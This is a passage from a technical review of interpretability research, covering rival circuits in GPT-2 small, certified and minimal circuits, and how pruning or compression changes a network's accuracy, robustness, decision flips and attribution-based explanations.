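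The standard for success was also fairly loose, because it was based only on the model's predictions for the two names. Chen, Jin and colleagues used another method, Edge Pruning, to test how much this matters. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% when they trained the masks only to choose the right name, and 34.0% when they trained them to match all the model's predictions.

They attribute the additional agreement to edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. That may be true, but a circuit meant to explain how the model works should arguably meet the stricter standard. With an overlap of 34%, the circuits still differ substantially, though much less than the headline result suggests.

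They also argue that these rivals differ from the backup parts behind the hydra effect, because both sub-networks are active when the model runs normally. However, their main experiments set every other edge to zero, which can change what the remaining parts do, as it did in pruned image classifiers. Comparing the values each edge carries in the isolated sub-network and in the full model would show how far A and B work side by side.

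### Three edges that are nearly enough

Chen, Jin and colleagues next looked for a core of edges common to all the sub-networks. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared every time, and those 11 alone were enough for an accuracy above 90%. If the same number of edges had been selected at random in each search, probably none would have appeared in all 20. The set of edges common to all searches can only stay the same or shrink as searches are added, yet the researchers present its shrinking as evidence against a core.

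They then found that three of the 11 edges reach 86.7% on their own. These edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), and from that head to the output.

Head 10.7 is a surprising head to find there, because Wang and colleagues classed it as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the right name in the full model. A possible explanation is that the three-edge version gives the head no information about where to attend, so it attends to all the words about equally. It would then lower the score of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once. The right name would win because it is mentioned less often, without the steps that Wang and colleagues traced. Checking the head's attention pattern would test this conjecture.

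The researchers also removed the three edges from the full model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is essential, and the table supports this. The table also shows that the full model does not depend on the chain, because cutting any one edge breaks the chain but barely affects accuracy. The damage from removing two edges must therefore involve other routes through the same parts.

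When the researchers barred the search from using any of the three edges, it found no sub-network with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. But it succeeded when they split the prompts by word order and searched for a separate sub-network for each kind. They take this to mean that the core only seems essential because the task mixes two kinds of prompt.

However, splitting the prompts makes the task much easier. The answer is the first name in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the second in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A sub-network given only one order can answer by position, without identifying which name is repeated. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the model can perform the original task without the core.

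### Why rival circuits may be common

The eight random weights from earlier also show why rival sub-networks might be hard to avoid. The weights 0.73 and 0.27 add up to 1.00, and three other weights, 0.62, 0.91 and −0.54, add up to 0.99. The number of possible selections doubles with every extra connection, so near-matches like this quickly become common.

Chen, Jin and colleagues developed this idea into a mathematical argument:

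1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores on each prompt, apart from a small error.
2. Divide the range of possible scores into small cells, so that sub-networks in the same cell give almost the same scores.
3. If there are more sub-networks than cells, at least two must fall in the same cell. If there are many more, some pair in the same cell will share few edges.
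4. If the model's top answer leads by a wide enough margin, small differences in the scores don't change the answer.

The counting in step 3 shows only that two sub-networks agree with each other, and both could be wrong in the same way. The theorem assumes that they also agree with the full model. The first step is doubtful too, because parts that compensate for each other do not make fixed contributions.

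The argument also weakens as the test becomes more varied, because each new prompt multiplies the number of cells. The proof uses a coarse graph with one edge for each head and MLP, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and at most 2¹⁵⁶ sub-networks. Even with only two cells per prompt, 157 prompts would give 2¹⁵⁷ cells, which is more than the number of sub-networks. The experiments are therefore better evidence for rival circuits than the theorem is.

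Chen, Jin and colleagues still regard the circuits as meaningful and causally relevant, but as examples of how the model's parts can do the task rather than as the one mechanism behind it. The evidence supports their warning against calling a circuit "the" mechanism. It is less convincing as evidence that every rival circuit shows how the full model works, as the three-edge result illustrates.

### Circuits with a mathematical guarantee

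Most studies check a circuit on a finite sample of inputs, so it could fail on an input just outside the sample. Hadad and colleagues instead search for circuits that come with a proof. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, treat the pair as one larger network, and use a program called a verifier to prove limits on how far their outputs can differ. They certify two properties:

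- Input robustness: the circuit's outputs stay within a set tolerance of the network's for every possible small change to the pixels of the chosen images, with the removed parts held at a fixed value.
- Patching robustness: on the chosen images, the outputs stay within the tolerance for every set of values that the removed parts could take on any input in a given region.

The second property partly addresses the objection about replacement values, because it covers a continuous range of values rather than a single arbitrary one.

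The researchers tested the method on small image classifiers from a competition for verification programs. They compared certified circuits with ordinary ones, which they had checked only on sampled inputs. The circuits' parts are neurons for the handwritten digits and filters for the other datasets. The third column gives the share of ordinary circuits that stayed within the tolerance for every small change. For certified circuits, this share is 100% by construction.

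| Images | Average parts, ordinary and certified | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 and 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runway images for taxiing aircraft | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Most ordinary circuits failed on inputs very close to the images they were tested on, while the certified ones needed only a few more parts. In the patching test, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by replacing removed parts with zeros or averages were robust.

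These guarantees cover only small changes to particular images, not new photographs or different kinds of picture, so they would not rule out the failures that Friedman and colleagues found. Each ordinary circuit took less than a second to find. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. A guarantee also does not show that a circuit is the only one that works. In the toy network, v₁ alone is correct on every input, and so is the pair v₂ and v₄.

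### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

One might hope to choose between rivals by taking the smallest. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", which the toy network illustrates:

| Condition on a faithful circuit | Example that meets it but not the next one |
|---|---|
| Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | the whole network |
| Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
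| Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ (strongest condition) |

The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ shows why testing parts one at a time is not enough. Removing any one of them gives a wrong answer, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which gives the right answer on its own.

The number of tests a search needs rises steeply with the strength of the condition. For a graph with 32,491 edges, such as GPT-2 small's, a search can meet the weakest condition with about 15 tests. Hadad and colleagues take the method for this from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham's 2025 study of the complexity of circuit discovery. Meeting the second condition can take about a billion tests, and checking every possible sub-network to find the smallest would take about 10⁹⁷⁸⁰ tests.

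Searching is easier if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Removing parts one at a time then produces a circuit that meets the third condition, with only one test per part. Under ordinary tests of faithfulness, however, adding parts can make a circuit unfaithful. In the toy network, v₁ is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the test requires both kinds of robustness and the range of replacement values meets certain conditions.

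Even then, finding the smallest circuit remains hard. For some groups of parts, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member. In the earlier example where a model's score depended on max(A, B), A and B formed one such group. With min(A, B), each part was a group by itself, so every faithful circuit had to contain both. The smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one part from every group. Choosing that set is a standard NP-complete problem, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. We also have to find the groups first, and there can be an enormous number of them.

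Hadad and colleagues therefore looked only for groups of up to three parts. This gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, the ordinary one-at-a-time search found a circuit whose size equaled that limit, which proves that no smaller one exists.

The smallest circuit is not necessarily the one the network uses. In the toy network, the smallest circuit is v₁, which copies x₂. If the network used only v₁, its output would not change when v₂ stopped working. But v₂ cancels v₃, so without v₂ the network would output x₁ ⊕ x₂.

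## What does pruning do to accuracy, rare cases and robustness?

A circuit can match the full model on the prompts used to find it and fail on others. The pruned networks that engineers build can have the same problem, even when they keep nearly all of their average accuracy after losing most of their weights. To learn about the original network from either kind of copy, we need to know on which inputs the copy still agrees with it, and average accuracy doesn't show that.

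### Removing the smallest weights

The most common method is magnitude pruning, which ranks weights by absolute value and sets the smallest to zero. Given the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and −0.05, pruning half leaves 0.9 and −0.6. Absolute value is only a rough guide to a weight's effect, because a weight of 0.05 on an input of 100 contributes 5, while a weight of 0.9 on an input of 0.1 contributes 0.09. Some methods therefore rank weights by their absolute value multiplied by the typical size of their input. Wanda, one such method, is widely used on language models.

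Engineers can prune a trained network once and fine-tune what is left, or prune gradually during training. In 2018, Frankle and Carbin proposed a third procedure. Their "lottery ticket hypothesis" is that a large network contains small sub-networks that could reach about the same accuracy if trained alone. The procedure looks for one as follows:

1. Train the full network.
2. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, starting with the smallest.
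3. Rewind the surviving weights to the values they had at the start of training, or early in it.
4. Train again, then go back to step 2.

Iterative pruning can fail to find a smaller network that keeps the original's accuracy. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) pruned a bird classifier in rounds, each removing 10% of the remaining weights, with brief fine-tuning in between. After twelve rounds, 28% of the weights were left (0.9¹²), and accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48%.

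Rewinding also limits what we can learn about the original network from a successful ticket. The ticket keeps some of the original's connections but none of its trained weights, so its accuracy is evidence of what a network with those connections can learn, but only indirect evidence of how the original network uses them.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after pruning:

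| | Pruned model right | Pruned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full model right | 660 | 40 |
| Full model wrong | 40 | 260 |

Each model gets 700 of the 1,000 questions right, so accuracy stays at 70%, but on 80 questions (8%) one model is right and the other is wrong. More than 80 answers could differ, because the models may give different wrong answers to some of the 260 questions that both get wrong.

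Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called these changes "flips" and counted them in compressed language models. Most of their evidence comes from quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits instead of removing it. Six quantization schemes changed accuracy by no more than 2% across seven tasks, but flipped up to 13.6% of outcomes. They also pruned Llama2-13b, once with Wanda and once by deleting its last layers. Both times, flips on MMLU exam questions increased steadily while accuracy barely changed.

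Gains and losses nearly cancel, which seems odd because a question with four options has three wrong answers and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. Llama2-70b had an average margin of 0.758 on MMLU questions it got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

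At those rates, a model that got 600 of 1,000 questions right would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If a third of the 53 became right, as chance would suggest, it would gain only 18. Dutta and colleagues note that the real share is usually higher, because the remaining options are not equally likely, but it would have to be about 57% for the gains to equal the losses. A model that got 900 right would lose 45 and change only 13 wrong answers, so its accuracy would fall even if all 13 became right. Gains and losses often nearly balance on these benchmarks, but we shouldn't expect that everywhere.

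### Changed decisions in newer language models

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 language models, including copies pruned by magnitude, by Wanda and by layer removal. A flip is any change in the top next token, whether or not either token is right. The flip rate was usually close to the total variation, which is half the sum of |p − q| over all tokens, where p and q are the next-token probabilities of the original model and its copy. The median ratio between them was 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.05 means roughly 5% of the top tokens changed.

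KL divergence, which many circuit searches use, is harder to convert into changed decisions. For small disturbances, the chance that a decision changes grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. If 100 tokens each have a divergence of 0.01, the average square root is 0.1. If one token has a divergence of 1 and the other 99 have none, the average divergence is still 0.01, but the average square root falls to 0.01, so we would expect about a tenth as many changed decisions.

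Felicio found this concentration of divergence on school mathematics problems, where the models are nearly certain of most tokens. When the compared copies came from different models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. For copies of one model on one text, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in only 0.2% of pairs. Comparing circuits for different tasks by KL divergence probably carries a similar risk, although keeping only a few percent of a model's edges disturbs the model more than most of the changes Felicio tested.

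Flips can also differ greatly in how much they affect accuracy. At the same KL divergence on the mathematics problems, magnitude pruning and Wanda flipped nearly the same share of Gemma-3-4B's tokens, but magnitude pruning lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8 points. Some flips may only replace one harmless wording with another. Felicio also counted flips while both models were given the same text, so an early mistake could not affect later steps the way it would if the pruned model wrote its own solution.

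### The images that pruned networks get wrong

Overall accuracy can change very little even when accuracy on a small group falls sharply. If a group makes up 1% of the images and accuracy on it falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such losses in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. For each of the 1,000 categories, they tested whether pruning changed accuracy by significantly more or less than it changed overall accuracy. For each of about 50,000 test images, they checked whether pruning changed the label that most networks gave.

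| Weights removed | Accuracy | Categories with a significant shift | Images whose usual label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| None, but rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Not all of these changes are due to compression. Testing 1,000 categories at the usual 5% level should flag about 50 by chance, so the counts of 58 and 68 are weak evidence of any effect. Rounding weights to 16 bits barely changes a network, yet it changed the usual label of more images than removing 30% of the weights did. The networks were probably almost evenly split on most of those images, so a few different predictions could change the usual label. But when 70% or 90% of the weights were removed, the numbers were well above these levels. The average fall in the harmed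 categories was also much larger than the average gain in the others, so the losses were concentrated.

The affected images tended to be hard ones, and even the unpruned networks got only 39.81% of them right. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images:

| Description | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Requires telling similar categories apart, such as two kinds of crab | 43.55% | 8.9% |
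| Shows several objects that could each be the answer | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Has a wrong or inadequate label | 20.05% | 8.90% |

Even when a changed label on such an image is not a mistake, it still differs from the original network's label, which matters if we want to explain that network.

The pattern is more worrying with photographs of people. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) studied a classifier that detects blonde hair in celebrity photographs. Pruning disproportionately affected images with attributes that were rare in the training data. Hooker and colleagues suggest that networks use much of their spare capacity for unusual examples, which would explain why pruning harms those first. Short training could, however, make pruning look more harmful than it is. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) used long training runs on the same collection because they gave higher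 accuracy and lower bias scores.

Hooker and colleagues trained every pruned network from its own random start, so their results show what heavily pruned networks tend to get wrong, rather than what one network lost to pruning.

### Corrupted images

"Robustness" can mean robustness to natural corruption, such as blur, fog or camera noise; to adversarial changes made by an attacker; or to noise in the network's weights or activations. Pruning can affect each kind differently.

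When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from their networks, the relative drop in accuracy was about 5% on ordinary images, 7.73% on images with changed brightness, and 40.11% on images with shot noise, a grainy kind of camera noise. A full network that got 30% of the grainy images right would therefore get about 18% right after pruning.

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, measured how much of a network one can remove before its accuracy falls by more than half a percentage point. They called this share its "prune potential". They compared each pruned network with its own unpruned parent on the same images, so the measure already allows for corrupted images being harder. These are the results for magnitude pruning, with the second column averaged over types of corruption:

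| Network | Prune potential, ordinary images | Prune potential, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8, a wide residual network (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 85.8% | 63.6% |

For ResNet20, the prune potential fell almost to zero on several kinds of noise, so nearly any pruning made the network worse on those images. When the researchers added nine types of corruption to the training images, the potential was again around 85% on images like those in the new training set, but it could still be much lower on some types of corruption left out of training. The added training did make accuracy on the left-out types more stable as the researchers removed weights. But both sets of corruptions included noise, blur, weather and digital effects, so this stability is only limited evidence that retraining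 prepares a network for an unfamiliar kind of change.

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that such losses come from unsuitable pruning methods. They removed between 50% and 95% of the weights from five networks trained on CIFAR-10, using six methods of three types:

| Type of method | Accuracy on corrupted images, compared with the full network |
|---|---|
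| Pruning once and fine-tuning, or pruning gradually during training | lower, especially when few weights remain |
| Pruning in rounds, rewinding the weights or only the learning-rate schedule | somewhat higher |
| Searching for a sub-network among random weights that are never trained | clearly higher, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary images |

The learning-rate schedule sets the size of the weight adjustments at each stage of training. Rewinding only the schedule means the network keeps its trained weights but goes through a full training run again.

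This explains Hooker and colleagues' result well, because they pruned gradually during training, but it does not explain Liebenwein and colleagues' results. They pruned in rounds and retrained on the original schedule after each round, which is almost the same as the schedule rewinding that Diffenderfer and colleagues found helpful.

Network size may explain some of the disagreement. Diffenderfer and colleagues found that larger networks could lose more weights and still gain robustness, and ResNet20 is small. But VGG16 is large, and its prune potential still fell by 17 points. The measures also differ. Liebenwein and colleagues applied the half-point limit to each corruption separately, while Diffenderfer and colleagues averaged accuracy over 15 corruptions, so gains on blur, for example, can offset losses on noise. Schedule rewinding also trains the network many times, so part of its benefit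 may come from the extra training.

All these experiments used convolutional networks, so the numbers may not carry over to vision transformers.

### Adversarial changes

Pruning can make a classifier harder to attack. For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and answers "yes" when its score is positive. For an image with pixel values 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 2.2. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε can lower the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights, or 4ε, so the answer changes once ε reaches 0.55. After the four small weights are pruned, the score is 2 and the attacker can lower it by only 2ε, so ε must reach 1 to change the answer.

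If the four faint pixels had values of 1.5 instead of 0.1, pruning would make the attack easier, lowering the required ε from 1.25 to 1. The effect also depends on the type of attack. If the limit applies to the total (Euclidean) length of the change rather than to each pixel, the attacker in the first example needs a length of 0.98 before pruning and 1.00 afterwards, so pruning makes little difference.

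Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, proved a general version of this contrast for linear classifiers. For deep networks, they proved that removing connections lowers a limit on how sharply the output can change, which should help against both types of attack. The proof assumes random removal, whereas magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. A low limit also doesn't make a network useful, since a network with no connections never changes its output. Consistent with this, they found that moderate sparsity made deep networks more robust but too much made them less robust.

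Liebenwein and colleagues call the evidence on how pruning affects adversarial robustness inconclusive. They list some studies in which robustness improved or stayed the same after pruning and others in which it declined.

The results are more favourable when researchers train for robustness directly. Adversarial training uses attacked images as training examples, but the resulting networks often resist attacks much better on training images than on new ones. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that suitable sparsity greatly reduces this gap while keeping accuracy competitive. *HYDRA* (2020), which is unrelated to the hydra effect, includes robustness in the objective used to choose which connections to prune. Such methods can produce small networks that resist attacks, but they don't show that pruning an ordinary network makes it more robust.

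### Noise inside the network

Parts of a network that seem redundant in accuracy tests may protect it against internal noise. Suppose 100 neurons carry the same signal, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1, and the next layer averages them. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If we keep only four of the neurons, it rises to 0.5. Without noise, the two versions give identical answers, so 96 of the neurons would seem unnecessary in an ordinary accuracy test.

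Pruning also acts much like internal noise. Felicio added random noise to the weights of language models and compared the effect with that of compression. At the same overall divergence, pruning individual weights shifted the gap between the top two tokens about as much as random noise did, and removing layers shifted it slightly less. This doesn't show whether a pruned model would tolerate further noise. If random noise of the same size changes about as many answers as pruning does, the changed answers may mostly be ones the model was nearly undecided about. To learn what the removed weights did, one could look for answers that pruning changes much more often than noise does.

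### Is the pruned network still a guide to the original?

A pruned network keeps much of the original network's behaviour. Liebenwein and colleagues found the 10% of pixels most informative to an unpruned ResNet20, then hid the rest. The networks pruned from it could still classify the images confidently, but a separately trained ResNet20 could not. When the researchers added noise to full images, the pruned networks also agreed with the original more often than the separate network did. The pixel result did not hold for the most heavily pruned network, which had lost 98% of its weights.

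However, similarity on most inputs does not help explain the original network on inputs where the two differ. If the full network recognises a fiddler crab and the pruned one labels it a rock crab, the pruned network cannot explain the correct answer, and the weights that made the difference may be among those removed. A high rate of overall agreement could easily hide such differences. If a rare group makes up 10% of images, two networks could agree on 92% of all images by agreeing on every common image and only a fifth of the rare ones. Studying the pruned network would then be a poor way to learn how the original handles the rare group.

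A pruned network that does better than the original has the same problem, as one of Friedman and colleagues' simplified models showed. When Tropeano and colleagues removed one attention layer from Llama-2, its accuracy on a set of film reviews rose from 62.3% to 78.0%, so the outcome must have changed for at least 15.7% of the reviews. Similarly, the sub-networks that Diffenderfer and colleagues found among random weights beat fully trained networks on corrupted images, but they contain none of the trained weights that make the full networks fail on those images.

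## Does an explanation of a pruned network hold for the original?

Suppose a researcher prunes a bird classifier and computes heat maps for one photograph, using both the original and the pruned network. The original network's map covers half the picture, while the pruned network's map highlights the bill. The pruned network is easier to explain, at least for this photograph, but its cleaner map doesn't show whether the original also relied on the bill.

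A small example shows how the two questions come apart. Let a network's score for three pixels be

score = x₁ + max(0, 5·(x₂ − x₃))

and let the pixels be 1, 0.501 and 0.5. The score is 1.005, and almost all of it comes from x₁. The gradient, which many attribution maps use, is 1 for x₁, 5 for x₂ and −5 for x₃, so the map highlights the other two pixels. If we prune the second term, the score barely changes and the map highlights x₁ alone. This map is cleaner, and it is correct for the pruned network. But raising x₂ by 0.1 still adds 0.5 to the original's score, and the new map hides that.

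Something similar may happen in trained networks. *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Tan, *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*. Tan removed the least important neurons after training, without fine-tuning, and found that the explanations could collapse even though the predictions stayed the same.

### Are pruned image classifiers easier to explain?

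Most of the image studies address this first question. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, used Network Dissection, which compares the places where a unit is active with image regions that people have labelled, such as "sky" or "striped". Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, report the main finding, that heavy pruning of ResNet-50 preserved most of the concepts people could recognise. This finding doesn't show whether the explanation of any prediction stayed the same, because a network can keep its "striped" units and still stop using them to recognise zebras.

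In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) pruned VGG-16 to a half, a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of its weights, made Grad-CAM heat maps, and collected people's judgements in 37,500 small online tasks. In one kind of task, people saw a photograph with two heat maps and chose the more reasonable map. Removing half the weights improved the network's accuracy, the raters' accuracy on tasks with a known answer, and the researchers' index of perceived explainability. Heavier pruning made the maps less explainable. These results show which maps people find helpful, but a map can look reasonable and still be wrong about the network. None of the judgements concern the original network's reasons for its predictions.

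In the ImageNette study, Suwal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten easy ImageNet categories and pruned it by the lottery-ticket procedure, which rewinds and retrains the surviving weights. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% at every level up to 70% pruning. They measured two properties of the attribution maps:

- Concentration, measured by the Gini index. It is 0 if every pixel has the same score and approaches 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it.
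- Attribution faithfulness, measured by a test called ROAD. It replaces the highest-scored pixels with a noisy blend of their neighbours and records how fast accuracy falls. A faster fall counts as a better map.

Maps became more concentrated after light pruning. On the ROAD test, plain gradient maps did best at about 20% pruning, while integrated gradients improved only beyond 30% and did best at 50% to 70%. The researchers also extracted the ten main visual patterns behind the category "parachute". Up to 20% pruning, these were mostly canopies and sky. By 70%, most were mixed or irrelevant, including unrelated textures and text.

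The most heavily pruned network was nearly as accurate as the full network, and its integrated-gradient maps were among the most faithful, but its concepts were the least coherent. The researchers judged the concepts by eye, and for only one category. They also didn't compare several full networks trained from different starting weights, so we can't tell how much the maps would have changed from retraining alone.

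The traffic-sign study covers American and German signs, with 10% to 20% of the networks' weights or filters removed. Its results are more mixed than its title suggests. The pruned networks' maps looked clearer to Suwal and colleagues. The Gini index barely changed for networks pruned after training, and for American signs it fell by up to 0.25 in networks pruned before training. Pruning generally improved results on the ROAD test for American signs, but the curves of the pruned and ordinary networks overlapped for German signs. Suwal and colleagues conclude that pruning consistently improves interpretability, but the German results don't support this.

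### Do the pruned networks use the same concepts?

Ghosh and Batmanghelich tested the second question directly by pruning a bird classifier and a skin-lesion classifier in 15 rounds and comparing each pruned network's explanations with the original's. For each version, they trained a linear model to predict the category from concepts they could read out of the network, such as "hooked bill" or "brown breast", and listed the three concepts with the largest weights.

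They published these lists for ten bird species. Counting how many of the original's 30 top concepts also appear in the pruned networks' lists gives:

| Weights left | Original top concepts that remain |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19 of 30 |
| 72.9% | 12 of 30 |
| 23% | 6 of 30 |

About a third of the top concepts changed after pruning removed the first tenth of the weights. The skin-lesion classifier changed too. With 23% of its weights left, its top concepts for a malignant lesion included a typical pigment network, which Ghosh and Batmanghelich call clinically irrelevant to malignancy. The heat map for a rusty blackbird also spread from the bird into the background.

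These counts probably exaggerate the change. Many of the concepts are near-duplicates, so replacing "grey breast" with "grey belly" counts as a change but matters little. Because the concepts are so similar, refitting the linear model could also redistribute its weights, even without pruning. Fitting it a second time to the unpruned network would show how much of the change is noise.

The linear model is also doubtful evidence of how the network classifies images. With 28% of the weights left, the bird classifier was right 48% of the time and the linear model 66%. The two must disagree on at least 18% of the images, so the top concepts can't fully explain the network's answers. As with probes, the lists are better evidence of which concepts someone could extract from the network than of how it reaches its answers.

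### Scoring an explanation by deleting words

Tropeano and colleagues ran the most extensive test on language models. They removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time and without retraining, from Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen-3 4B and Qwen-3 8B. Their eight datasets covered science questions, yes/no questions about a passage, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another.

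They used two attribution methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP. Both need only the model's outputs and work in much the same way:

1. Make many copies of the text with different words missing.
2. Record the model's confidence in its original answer on each copy.
3. Fit a linear model, confidence ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing.
4. Use each weight wᵢ as that word's attribution score.

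LIME gives more influence to copies that resemble the original text. Kernel SHAP sets the influence of each copy so that the weights estimate Shapley values. Tropeano and colleagues made three copies per token (roughly, a word), so a 100-token text gives 300 data points for estimating 100 weights. The estimates are therefore noisy, and the researchers averaged their results over three runs.

Two deletion tests then score the attributions. If m(x) is the model's confidence in its answer on text x, and rₖ is the top k% of tokens by attribution, then

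comprehensiveness = average over k of [m(x) − m(x without rₖ)]

sufficiency = average over k of [m(x) − m(rₖ alone)]

The researchers used the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is positive. At one value of k, removing the top tokens lowers its confidence to 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. Keeping only those tokens lowers it to 85%, so sufficiency is 0.05. A better explanation has higher comprehensiveness but lower sufficiency, which makes the name "sufficiency" confusing.

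They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For example, suppose that 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 50%. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

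### What changed while accuracy held

These are some of the published results, with LIME as the attribution method:

| Model and task | Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, yes/no questions | 0 | 77.7% | 0.282 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| | 7 | 78.3% | 0.232 | 0.104 | 0.055 |
| | 8 | 76.5% | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| Llama-3, yes/no questions | 0 | 82.1% | 0.384 | 0.127 | 0.060 |
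| | 1 | 82.0% | 0.088 | 0.349 | 0.059 |
| | 3 | 82.1% | 0.369 | 0.126 | 0.056 |
| Mistral, sentiment of tweets | 0 | 45.7% | 0.214 | 0.464 | 0.195 |
| | 9 | 45.5% | 0.310 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

Removing eight layers from Llama-2 cut comprehensiveness by more than half and more than doubled the calibration error, with no statistically significant change in accuracy. In Mistral, calibration got much worse while both explanation scores improved, so calibration and explanation quality need to be measured separately.

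Tropeano and colleagues found that attribution faithfulness got worse after pruning in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, and calibration got worse in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Llama-3 was the main exception for faithfulness, which got worse in only half of its combinations. Some individual results improved. With ten layers removed, Mistral's comprehensiveness on easy science questions rose from 0.266 to 0.294, while its accuracy fell by about a point.

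The strangest result came from Llama-3, where removing a single layer nearly destroyed the explanation score and removing two more restored it. Kernel SHAP showed the same dip, and so did LIME on three other datasets. The version without three layers also lacks the layer removed first, so good scores don't depend on that layer. Perhaps the removed layers partly counteract each other, so that removing only one leaves an uncorrected effect, but the researchers didn't test this. Accuracy and calibration barely changed on intact texts, and the difference appeared mainly on texts with words missing.

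The result also depends on the attribution method. Llama-2's large fall at eight layers appears mostly with LIME. With Kernel SHAP, comprehensiveness fell only from 0.118 to 0.096, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Stable accuracy isn't always informative, either. On one set of film reviews, Llama-2 scored 49.4% before pruning and exactly 49.1% at 15 of the 16 pruning levels, which suggests that it gave the same answer to every review. Comprehensiveness meanwhile ranged from −0.012 to 0.271. Asking whether an explanation survives pruning is of little use if the model was only guessing before it was pruned.

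Calibration has a similar weakness. Llama-2's calibration error on the yes/no questions fell to its lowest value, 0.018, after removing 15 layers had reduced its accuracy to 68.8%. If 62% of the right answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" with 62% confidence gets a perfect calibration score. Pruning can also improve calibration with little loss of accuracy. When Qwen-3 8B lost nine layers, its calibration error on tweets fell from 0.280 to 0.147, while its accuracy fell only from 65.6% to 64.2%, probably because the full model was overconfident and pruning lowered its confidence.

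### Did the explanations become less true?

Lower confidence could also explain part of the fall in comprehensiveness, as Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose deleting the top words lowers the full model's confidence from 90% to 50%, for a score of 0.40. A pruned model might rely on the same words but start at 70% and also fall to 50%. Its score would be only 0.20, although the explanation is just as accurate. Lower confidence would tend to reduce sufficiency too, and sufficiency often fell in these experiments.

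Comparing the word rankings avoids this problem and is the only part of the study that addresses whether an explanation carries over to the original. The researchers measured how many of the top 5, 10 and 20 words the pruned and full models shared. For Mistral on easy science questions, removing one layer left nearly all the top LIME words the same. The overlap generally declined as more layers were removed.

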